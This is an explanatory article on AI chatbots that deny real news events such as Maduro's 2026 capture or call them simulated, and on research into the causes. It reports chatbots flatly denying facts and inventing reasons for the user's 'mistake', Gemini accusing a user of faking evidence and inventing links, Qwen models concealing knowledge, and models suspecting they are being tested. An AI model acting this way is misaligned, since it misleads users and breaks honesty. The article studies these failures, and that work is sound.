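# Chatbots that evade questions about real events or call them fictional or simulated

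## What a non-answer about a real event looks like

A growing number of people ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the news. Some of the replies are *non-answers*, which don't give the user the fact they asked for. A chatbot may decline to discuss an event, change the subject or say it doesn't know. It may also state that a real, well-documented event never took place, or that the news reports about it are fictional, hypothetical or simulated. Researchers, journalists and ordinary users have published many examples, and they disagree about the cause.

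The question "Why did the United States capture Nicolás Maduro in January 2026?" is enough to show the range of non-answers. On 3 January, US forces seized Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas and took them to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Both pleaded not guilty. In That Howling Infinite's blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* reprints an Associated Press report from April 2026 with these facts. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, notes that President Trump announced the capture the same morning and that his administration confirmed it. Three weeks later, Sullivan (2026), in *Trump says U.S. used 'discombobulator' weapon in Maduro raid*, covered Trump's comments on the equipment. The event itself is not in doubt, but people disagree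 about how to describe it. Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, and other ruling-party leaders call it a kidnapping.

The sample replies below are all invented, to put the forms side by side.

| Form | Invented sample reply | What the user learns about the capture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "US forces took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Venezuela's leaders call it a kidnapping." | It happened, and what each side says about it |
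| Admission of a cutoff | "My training data ends in early 2025. This may have happened since then, and I can't confirm it." | Nothing, but the user knows to look elsewhere |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic." | Nothing |
| Change of subject | "Relations between Venezuela and the United States have a long and complex history." | Nothing |
| Feigned ignorance | "I have no information about that" (from a model that does have it) | Nothing, plus a falsehood about the model |
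| Flat denial | "The United States has not captured Maduro. He is in Caracas." | That it did not happen |
| Fiction label | "This appears to be a hypothetical scenario or a fabricated report." | That it is not real |

Chatbots often combine a flat denial with a claim that the event is fictional. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a test that WIRED magazine ran within hours of the raid. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity, an AI search service, denied the capture and attributed any claims of it to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". *In That Howling Infinite* describes an exchange in April in which its writer pasted a BBC article into ChatGPT. ChatGPT called the article fabricated or corrupted, partly because the byline was missing spaces, which tends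 to happen when text is copied from a web page. It responded the same way to an Associated Press report, and before long it was describing the writer's evidence as "an increasingly sophisticated simulation" of a capture that it said had not occurred.

Developers can train a model to admit ignorance in different ways. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for generating pairs of good and bad answers, from which a model learns to prefer the good one. The model has a pretend knowledge cutoff of December 2035, and the questions concern invented events. If the event supposedly took place between 2030 and 2035, the good answer is that the model has no record of it. If the date is 2036 or later, the good answer is that the event falls after the cutoff. In both cases the bad answer is a confident invention. The distinction matters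 for the Maduro question because "I have no record of any such capture" is literally true of a model whose data ends in 2025, but a reader could easily take it as a polite denial.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

The model behind a chatbot first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. The *training cutoff* is the date after which there is little or no training data, and people may use the model long after that date. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a year before the raid on Caracas.

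The data also gives the model a rough estimate of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with verb tenses. A model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", but switches to "is" or "will" when the year is late enough. The year of the switch is the model's implicit present. Across 13 models that had been through only this first stage of training, the implicit present fell within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average.

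The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, often written by another model. SFT turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. It also makes the model give a consistent answer when somebody asks what year it is. Before SFT, a small open model called OLMo2-1B gave years that varied with the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it gave 2023 every time. Developers usually follow SFT with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, human raters or an automatic grader score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either stage can teach a model to admit ignorance or to avoid a subject.

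A chatbot reads its *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, before it reads the user's question. These instructions often include today's date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well models apply that date. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with a dated system prompt and then tried 351 different years. The model stated the prompted year correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7 per cent of cases. Larger models did not reliably do better. Among nine other open models, the best on tenses, with 27 billion parameters, matched the prompted year in 53.3 per cent of cases, but one with 9 billion did so in only 1.1 per cent. A model can therefore state that it is 2026 and still write about 2026 as if it were in the future. This looks like a plausible cause of *date confusion*, in which a model does not believe the date it is given.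 But the experiment tested grammar in open, mostly small models, so it does not show that the same mismatch makes a commercial chatbot reject a news report.

Most chatbots can search the web, and a search would settle the Maduro question in seconds. But searching costs money and slows the reply, so an automatic system determines from the question's wording and context whether to run a search. This is called *search routing*, and according to CJR, the companies do not disclose how theirs works. Without a search, the model has only its training data and whatever the user has typed.

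Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can often read this *visible reasoning*, usually as a summary.

### Labels in the answer and labels in the reasoning

A chatbot may call a real event fictional in its reasoning but not in its answer. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who leads the Department of War. Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had taken the dates and names in its search results as signs of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, about Vice President Vance hosting a podcast from the White House, Gemini called the search results "almost certainly simulated" in its reasoning and supposed that the whole exchange was a test. Researchers call that supposition *evaluation awareness*, whether or not it is correct. Gemini then decided to treat the results as current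 reality anyway.

Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that in November 2025 Gemini 3, running without an internet connection, did not believe the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy when he told it the date, and accused him of trickery. It apologised once it could look things up.

These cases should be counted separately. A user whom a chatbot accuses of lying about the year has reason to complain, but someone who reads only the answer about Hegseth has been told the truth. A study that counted labels in the reasoning would find many more than a study of answers would, and neither count could substitute for the other. Hidden labels can still cause harm, however. When jefftk asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini concluded in its reasoning that he wanted a forecast written as news, and it planned to fill out the list with scheduled events. He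 says that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer in the end, but a plan like that could lead it to give predictions to a user who asked for facts.

### Denial, refusal and concealment

Refusals and denials are both non-answers because they leave the user's question unanswered, but it makes little sense to score a denial as a refusal. A chatbot that refuses says only that it will not or cannot answer. This makes no claim about Maduro that could be false, and the user knows the question is still open. With a denial, a user who asked why Maduro was captured is told that the capture didn't happen, and if that is false, he is worse off than before he asked.

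However, denial is sometimes the right reply. If a user asks why the United States captured Maduro in 2019, a good chatbot should point out that it did not. The question rests on a *false premise*, meaning it takes something untrue for granted. *RefusalBench* (2025), a set of tests for when a model should decline to answer from a given text, treats missing information and false premises as separate grounds for declining. It also includes mild cases where the premise does not matter. For example, if a question asks who directed a film "after winning Best Picture" and the text never mentions the award, the model should just name the director. A wrong denial of the Maduro capture can be worded exactly like a correct reply to a question with a false premise, so the only way to tell them apart is to check what happened in Caracas.

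Readers can't detect concealment from the wording either. A model may say "I have no information about that" because its training data ends before the event, or because it is withholding what it knows. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) found such withholding in Chinese models from the Qwen family. When asked politically sensitive questions, these models would refuse, deflect, leave out information or give government-aligned answers. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to suppress that behaviour, the models showed substantial knowledge of the same subjects.

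ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro capture, by contrast, looks like an error rather than a lie. Nothing in the published exchanges suggests that the model had information about the capture and hid it. It was wrong and stood by the mistake despite good evidence. In the reply about Hegseth, Gemini expressed doubt in its reasoning but gave a true answer. Telling an error from a lie takes more than a transcript and usually requires independent evidence of what the model knows.

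### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model's training data ends before the event and the chatbot did not search for newer information. A more surprising one is that the model has been trained on so many tests and made-up scenarios that it mistakes real news for another of them. Others blame developers, who they say train or instruct their models to avoid certain subjects. Some of these replies may be defensible, because a chatbot has good reason to doubt a startling claim it cannot verify.

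The defence is stronger than the Maduro transcripts might suggest. Convincing fakes about the capture did circulate. EBU Spotlight found that some of the viral photographs came from Google's AI tools, and PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in clips of supposed celebrations. A chatbot's willingness to contradict users can also be useful. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread.

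More than one of these explanations can apply to a single reply. They differ on what triggers the replies, whether the replies are dishonest, and how they affect users' trust. If outdated knowledge is the cause, the problem should appear with recent events and lessen when search is on. Suspicion of a simulation should appear with unfamiliar dates and questions that resemble a test, and it might persist after a search, as it did in Gemini's reasoning. Avoidance should depend on the subject, however old the event. Reasonable doubt should weaken as good evidence comes in.

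A routine event is more useful for choosing among these explanations than Maduro's capture, which was recent, startling and politically charged all at once. In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, Abe Gurko, who writes on Substack as abewontbesilent, describes how ChatGPT insisted in April 2026 that Eric Adams was mayor of New York, though Zohran Mamdani had held the office since 1 January. A change of mayor is not an extraordinary claim, so outdated knowledge explains the error much better than reasonable doubt does.

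### What a single transcript can show

Most of the published cases, like Gurko's, are accounts of one person's conversation. Most of the rest are small tests by the press. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) put the same questions about the raid to several chatbots. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* asked three chatbots five questions in September 2026 and found that some of Claude's answers were out of date even with search on.

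A genuine transcript proves that a product gave a certain reply at least once. It also preserves the exact wording and the course of the argument, which a percentage would lose. But it doesn't show how often the reply occurs, because people tend to publish the conversations that annoyed them and rarely publish correct answers. Press tests are somewhat better in this respect because they also report the successes. For example, Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the Maduro question right in WIRED's test.

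The answers in a transcript are hard to reproduce. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of these systems, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED did and thought OpenAI had already patched the error. The Tow Center sent the same prompt two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. A patch would explain both results, but so would a router that only sometimes searches the web. The denial that In That Howling Infinite received three months later fits the router explanation better.

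The replies in a long argument are also not independent trials, because the model generates each one from the whole conversation so far. By the time the blogger pasted in a presidential speech, that conversation included pages of the model's own denials. It shows that ChatGPT could persist in a denial despite good evidence, but not whether the model would have rejected the same speech at the start of a new chat. ChatGPT's later apology and the diagnosis the blogger got from Claude don't establish the cause either, since both are more generated text. Finding the cause would require asking a known version of the model the same question many times and changing one thing at a time, such as the date in the system prompt or whether search is on.

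## The view that the model is out of date and did not search

The simplest explanation for the Maduro denials is that the chatbots did not search, so they described the world as it was in their training data, when Maduro was still president. Much of the evidence comes from a small test by WIRED, which is unusually useful because the news was only hours old and two of the four services answered correctly.

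### WIRED's test on the morning of the raid

The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) dates Nicolás Maduro's capture to early Saturday, 3 January. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used their free, default versions because most people use those. WIRED also put the question to Perplexity. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the WIRED article at length.

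Claude and Gemini answered correctly. After saying "That didn't happen", ChatGPT added that there had been no invasion or arrest and that Maduro was still in power. It then described recent tensions between the two countries and suggested reasons for what it took to be the user's mistake, such as sensational headlines or "confusing sanctions, charges, or rhetoric with actual military action".

Perplexity replied that the premise had no support in "credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It attributed such claims to "hypothetical scenarios", which it contrasted with "factual events". CJR grants that this answer is technically accurate, since it mentions late 2025. That seems too generous, because the date applies only to the statement that Maduro was in office. Perplexity also said, without giving a date, that no invasion had taken place,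 and by 9 a.m. there was plenty of credible reporting.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect

WIRED called the errors "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so the model could not have learned about the raid in training. Marcus told WIRED that "pure LLMs", meaning large language models without tools, "are inevitably stuck in the past". In his view, they correlate words and have no stable picture of the world that they could revise. He says companies then add search and human corrections, fixing embarrassing errors as they come up. His evidence for the human corrections is thin because it rests on the correct answers he got in a brief retest.

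The Tow Center disagreed with WIRED about the cause. It argued in CJR that ChatGPT would give stale answers consistently if the cutoff were the real limit. But the Tow Center's own prompt on 5 January had produced a correct answer, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days. Several Slashdot commenters reported correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on the afternoon of the raid. They are anonymous, but their reports fit what Marcus saw. The Tow Center concluded that search routing was at fault and called this "a product defect", because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask".

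These two accounts are partly compatible. The routing left the model to answer without searching, and its training cutoff meant that such an answer would be wrong. "Expected behavior" is a fair description of a language model without search. But WIRED was testing a product with a search tool, so the Tow Center's description fits better for a question about that morning's news.

A conversation that Republic World published on 5 January also supports the routing explanation. Its reporter first asked ChatGPT whether Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculative. Later it stated that Trump "is not the sitting US president", and it called the capture fictitious when the reporter asked about international law. The training data can't have changed between messages, so ChatGPT probably searched the web before answering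 some of them and answered others from memory.

The slip about Trump also hints at the age of the model's training data. Republic World gives August 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-5.2, the latest model at the time. By then Trump had been in office for seven months. The error fits better with the September 2024 cutoff that CJR reports, because Joe Biden was president then. Either ChatGPT was using an older model for those replies, or GPT-5.2 had learned poorly from its most recent training data.

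Perplexity gave a different explanation. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, something about the wording or context led Perplexity to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on stale data. The fakes that EBU Spotlight documented may well have made a fraud filter more sensitive. But this is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check it. If it is true, the filter is more likely to flag a question about a real event when the event is startling, and Perplexity would then use less computing power on the questions that most need checking.

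### From the question to the denial

The model often decides whether to search, guided by the developer's instructions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 1,000 real user prompts, sent through the companies' programming interfaces. Half of the prompts had triggered a search when people originally typed them into ChatGPT. The table shows how often each model searched and how another model rated the accuracy of its answers to those prompts, out of 5, with search on and off.

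| Model | Searches per 1,000 prompts | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

The accuracy ratings are rough. In a check of 30 answers, they came within a point of the human rating only 67 per cent of the time. The search counts are more reliable, and the gap between 140 and 825 is large given that the prompts were identical. When a user asks two chatbots about this morning's news, one may search while the other answers from its training data.

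The researchers also swapped the search instructions between OpenAI models, using system prompts that other people had extracted and published. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and on only 169 with those of o4-mini. So a developer can change how often a model searches by rewriting a few sentences, but most of the tendency comes from the model. Consumer apps may have further routing layers that this kind of experiment would miss.

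Searching for every question adds cost and delay, and it can make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines searches that can't improve the reply, for example when nobody knows the answer or the question has a false premise. Irrelevant results can then make a model less likely to reply that it has no answer. Claude's row in the table also suggests that heavy searching doesn't guarantee accuracy. Developers have good reasons to limit search, but they need a way to recognise the questions that require it.

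The wording of a question seems to be one of the signals models use to decide whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about facts from news articles dated 17 and 18 November 2025, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 per cent of the news questions and 1 per cent of the others, which is close to ideal. But when the news questions had no time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini's search rate fell from 98 to 82 per cent and Grok's from 99 to 77. Mistral Small, which rarely searched anyway, fell from 34 per cent to 2.

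WIRED's question, at least as Slashdot words it, doesn't indicate when the invasion happened, so "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela" could be read as a question about history. This may have made a search less likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT did search when the Tow Center sent the same prompt.

Without a search, the model relies on its training data. In September 2024 Maduro was president, and many documents would have described him that way, but none would have described his arrest. The user asks about it as a fact, so the model has to conclude either that the arrest took place after the data ended or that the user is wrong. ChatGPT and Perplexity both concluded that the user was wrong.

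After writing "That didn't happen", ChatGPT suggested that sensational headlines and social media rumours might have led somebody to think it did. These are common causes of false beliefs, so they were a plausible way to continue the text, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT had looked at any headlines. Marcus calls the explanation a "complete fabrication", which seems right.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan may have come across the same process by accident. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, appeared to search for many of the news questions but then chose "not enough information" anyway. In 31 of those 79 cases, the reason it gave mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that the search results never reached the final answer, perhaps because their software cut the output off at 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If they are right, Haiku had only its old knowledge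 to go on when it labelled dates in November 2025 this way. The case is suggestive at best, since the researchers say that their setup makes Haiku's behaviour here uninterpretable.

### Why the answer isn't "I don't know"

Models that lack information about an event differ in how often they refuse to answer questions about it. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates training cutoffs by asking about datable events, found that refusal rates on events after the cutoff ranged from 13 per cent for Gemma 3-4B to 99 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *LLMLagBench* attributes this spread to differences in the later stages of the models' training.

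Models have some ability to detect gaps in their knowledge. Pathirage and Srijomkwan reran their questions with search off. Every question included a "not enough information" option, which the five models chose for between 43 and 77 per cent of the news questions but for no more than 0.5 per cent of the general-knowledge ones. However, a model may not search even when it detects a gap. With search available, Mistral Small did not search for 152 of the news questions, and it chose "not enough information" for 90 of those. It searched for 39 and got 38 of them right.

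Research on the internal workings of models offers a possible reason why the Maduro question did not trigger this kind of caution. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found some that respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By adjusting these components, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

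The names in WIRED's question, such as "Nicolás Maduro" and "Venezuela", are all famous, so a detector for unfamiliar names should not respond to them. Only the event is unfamiliar, because it combines well-known people and countries in a new way. If a chatbot's "I don't know" depends heavily on recognising names, it might be more likely to give that answer to a question about an obscure Venezuelan judge than to one about the president. This is an extrapolation, because Ferrando and colleagues studied entities and not news events, but it would be easy to test.

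Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked at the decision to withhold an answer more directly. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single detail. For missing knowledge, one question might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. Inside a model, each question produces a long list of numbers at every layer of processing. The researchers averaged these lists over 64 questions of each type and subtracted one average from the other:

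*r* = (average for unanswerable questions) − (average for answerable questions)

The result, scaled to length 1, is an "abstention direction", *r*. The researchers then added a multiple of *r* to the model's activity, *x*, while the model was answering, so that *x* became *x* + *m* · *r*. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a positive *m* made the model withhold answers more often, and a negative *m* less often. The researchers found similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Each direction also affected the other two kinds of question, so the three directions seem to share a component.

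This experiment helps explain why a model could answer instead of abstaining. The tendency to withhold an answer can be stronger or weaker, and training can presumably shift it. The experiment used fictional names to create questions beyond the model's knowledge, which is sensible because a model has no training data about an invented novel such as *Starlight Reverie*. But it also has none about a real event too recent to be in that data, such as the capture of Maduro. A model that has learned to say "this appears to be fictional" about the novel could easily say it about the capture.

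None of this explains why a chatbot would claim that the event didn't happen. The most convincing reason is that the model infers this from the absence of any record, an inference that is usually right. Millions of pages about Venezuela would surely mention the arrest of its president, so the absence of any record of an arrest in 2019 is excellent evidence that there wasn't one. But if the training data ends in 2024, the same absence is no evidence about January 2026. To avoid the mistake, the model has to recognize that the event falls after its cutoff. WIRED's question gave no date, and even a date in the system prompt might not have helped, because the models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested applied theirs unreliably.

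Training may remove other mistakes without correcting this one. In the training pairs from *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, the bad answer is always made up. A model could learn from them never to invent a disaster, yet get no practice at avoiding the opposite error of denying a real one.

### What search has changed since 2024

Two years before the raid, chatbots failed at news in a different way, often by saying they were unable to provide it. The Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’* describes tests from January and February 2024, in which researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini) for the top five headlines from 150 news websites in ten countries. ChatGPT returned no news 52 to 54 per cent of the time, and Bard 95 per cent. Almost all of these replies said the chatbot was unable to do it. Only 8 to 10 per cent of the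 headline requests to ChatGPT produced a current top story.

Some of that happened because many publishers were blocking ChatGPT from their sites, not because of the model. ChatGPT returned no news for 86 per cent of requests about those publishers, compared with 20 per cent for the others. Web access was also so rare at the time that the researchers had to use ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid version for businesses, because it was the only version connected to the internet.

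Search has since reached the free versions. Amani and colleagues also analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people, and found that the share of replies involving a search rose over time on all four platforms they studied. Over the whole collection, only about 6 per cent of ChatGPT's replies and 3 per cent of Claude's involved a search, although most conversations aren't about the news.

The improvement can also make failures harder to notice. Someone who got an "I'm unable to" message in 2024 knew that they had learned nothing. In 2026 the same person will usually get an answer, often a correct one, but may get no warning when the search doesn't run. Asking for headlines is a different task from asking why something happened, so the two tests can't show that denials have become more common, but they do show that a chatbot can fail to report news without denying that it happened.

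Later tests from 2026 suggest that search itself has become a common source of error. An updated version of the study by Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, includes tests from August 2026 with 288 questions, such as who currently runs a certain company, whose answers had all changed since the models' cutoffs. The four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, usually searched but answered only 61 to 71 per cent of the questions correctly. With a separate Google search pipeline the figures were 85 to 91 per cent, so the information was available. Most failures came from poor search queries and poor choices of source. However, Kale's questions used words like "currently", which encourage a search, so they may understate how often a model would skip the search on a question like WIRED's.

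Journalists have also found mixed results. In an earlier European Broadcasting Union study, summarised in Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*, reporters checked more than 3,000 answers about the news from four chatbots. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent and major accuracy issues in 20 per cent. In August 2026 the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that several models repeated false claims even after Full Fact had published corrections, which a good search should have found. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard that Huo describes, chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading foreign propaganda uncritically, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. None of these studies counted flat denials of real events, so there is no good figure for how often WIRED's result would recur today.

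Stale knowledge and a skipped search are a very good explanation for what ChatGPT told WIRED. They account for the wrong president, the correct answers a few hours later and the success of Claude and Gemini on the same morning. They are a weaker explanation for why ChatGPT still didn't accept the missing news in April after In That Howling Infinite pasted it in. They can't explain why Gemini, with current search results in its context, called those results simulated.

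## The view that training makes the model suspect a simulation

Some users and researchers think Gemini doubts current news because its later training included so many tests and invented scenarios that it mistakes the real world for another one. Nearly all of the evidence concerns Google's Gemini models, which have disputed the date in their visible reasoning since at least April 2025.

### Early complaints about Gemini 2.5

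The thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), on Google's developer forum, begins with a programmer who was fixing a script. Gemini 2.5 had noted in its reasoning that the dates in the script's output were "far in the future" and that the clock on the programmer's machine might be wrong. The programmer told it that the date was 3 April 2025. Gemini then listed a typo (which it rated most likely), a sincere mistake, a test of its knowledge and a badly set clock as possible explanations, but did not list the possibility that the programmer was right. It replied that its "internal system clock" gave the year as 2024, although, as another user pointed out, language models have no such clock.

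The users disagreed about the cause. One explained that models in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, have no tools unless the user switches them on, so nothing there would tell Gemini the date. Another insisted that Gemini had known the date in AI Studio only days earlier and that something had since broken. Either way, Gemini lacked the date and relied on its training data, so outdated knowledge is enough to explain the wrong year. One user said the model kept blaming a software fault on a wrong system date, so he wasted time looking for a problem that didn't exist.

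In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025), another complaint from the same forum, Gemini was reviewing a long document. It correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025, but objected that the document described future events as if they had happened, such as the January 2025 fires in southern California and the writer's visits to web pages on 1 April. A missing date can't explain this objection. Gemini also asked whether the document was meant as a "scenario analysis", suggesting that three months of real events were hypothetical. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a similar mismatch in verb tenses, where a model could state a date without writing as though it were true.

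### Gemini 3 and the evidence it rejected

In November 2025, a day before Gemini 3's release, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued with the model about the date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reprints Karpathy's account in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. When Karpathy gave it articles and images as proof, Gemini accused him of using AI to fake them. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were generated, listed "dead giveaways", and cited tiny details in image-search thumbnails as further proof. Gemini accepted the date only after Karpathy noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the Google Search tool. According to BusinessGhana (2025), Gemini then called its earlier replies "gaslighting".

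The story spread widely, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that training made Gemini suspicious. Karpathy thought he might have been given an earlier version with "a stale system prompt". If the developer's instructions gave an old date, Gemini had some reason to doubt a user who contradicted them. It also dropped its objection after using a search tool, whose results are harder to forge than a pasted article. The "dead giveaways" are harder to excuse. The Wikipedia entries were real, so Gemini had either invented flaws or treated ordinary details as flaws.

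In another case from that month, the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, so a stale prompt was not the problem. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, had asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. According to her LessWrong post, which Mowshowitz quotes, Gemini took the date to be in the future and wrote in its reasoning that it must treat her text as "a purely fictional scenario". It also counted GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as part of an "imagined future". The edits it returned showed no sign of this.

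Blair got the help she asked for, but the label may still have affected the work. Gemini's plan was to edit for "flow, clarity, and internal consistency", which would suit a short story. An editor of nonfiction would also check for factual errors, and it's hard to see how a model could do that for events it treats as imaginary.

Blair also asked Gemini directly how likely it was to be in a simulated environment, and it often put the chance above 99 per cent. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10 to 65 per cent. These numbers are weak evidence, since the question itself raises the idea and the estimates vary so much. More useful evidence comes from another user, cited by Mowshowitz, who found that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his sessions with Cursor, a code editor. It sometimes doubted web search results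 too, so search didn't always resolve the problem as it had for Karpathy.

jefftk saw the same thing in February 2026. Besides the questions about Pete Hegseth and JD Vance, he asked which language models were at the frontier. Gemini's search results mentioned GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, and its reasoning described them as speculative models from "hypothetical scenarios". On the Vance question, where it called the results "almost certainly simulated", it gave a further reason for thinking so: the prompt set the current time to 12 February 2026. Developers put the date in the prompt so that the model will know what day it is, but Gemini took it as one more sign of a test.

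A model that merely lacked information should become more accurate as it reads more. But if it treats every date after 2024 as a sign of fiction, each new article makes the fiction look more elaborate. Gemini usually avoided this problem by answering as if the results were real.

In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes how Gemini offered to add references to his website for some claims about a war. All the links were dead because Gemini had made them up, and it explained that it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave him working links to current pages. He wondered whether Google had trained the coding model differently, but a simpler possibility is that the Gemini website ran a search and the coding tool didn't.

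### Causes that users proposed

Blair attributed the behavior to too much reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a grader scores the model on tasks, many of them set in artificial environments with made-up companies, files and dates. Guessing what the grader is looking for tends to raise the score, so the model may learn to act as if it is always being graded. Blair added that this habit might have raised Gemini's test scores, which would have given Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, little reason to remove it. This is speculation, but it accounts for the frequent mentions of tests in the model's reasoning.

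A related idea is that Gemini is overfitted to tests, meaning its training resembles them too closely. Karpathy warned, about benchmarks in general, that developers face strong pressure to train on material similar to the public ones. Mowshowitz suggests that documents about tests could also leak into the training data. Tests often include a "canary string", a unique code that lets developers find and exclude such documents. He reports that Google searches for the contents of the tests instead of the string, so documents that only discuss tests could get through. A model that has read many such documents would presumably know more about what tests look like.

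Mowshowitz also cites a result that may help explain why Gemini constructs such elaborate stories. On a factual test by the company Artificial Analysis, models can decline to answer. When Gemini 3 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time instead of declining, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Gemini 3 seems to have had little training in responses like "I can't tell whether this is real", which would be a good response to a surprising article.

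One commenter on jefftk's post wondered whether training a model to resist *prompt injection* could make it suspicious of anything strange, including the news. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. These attacks often work by getting the model to believe something strange about its situation.

The last proposal concerns the model's *persona*. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. Later training uses thousands of responses from one assistant, and the model may learn from them what sort of character would write them all. If that character seems suspicious and fond of puzzles, the model might doubt a date even if no training example taught it to.

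These proposals lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning is the cause, a Gemini model that never went through it should accept the date. If talk of simulations in the training data is the cause, replacing those examples should help more than replacing others. And if persona is the cause, deleting the obvious examples should do little, because the remaining ones still portray the same character.

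### Google DeepMind's experiments

DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team tested several of these predictions in a series of informal research updates in 2026. In one, the team compared the public versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised prompts from AI Studio users. The team also recorded how often a model noticed that it was in a test. The two sets of models behaved very similarly, although the team had expected the later stages to matter.

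In the next update, Google DeepMind measured date confusion with 800 prompts that ask the model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model reads the reasoning and the answer, and the score is the percentage of responses in which either expresses doubt that it is 2026. Gemini models with only SFT show this doubt.

To find the source, the team trained the same model on the same prompts and changed only who had written the responses. The student was Gemini 3 Flash after its first stage of training. The prompts were 10,000 random ones from the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion. For each prompt the team had four possible responses:

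- the original response from the Olmo data, written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1
- one from Gemini 3.1 Pro
- one from Kimi K2.5
- one from GLM 5.1

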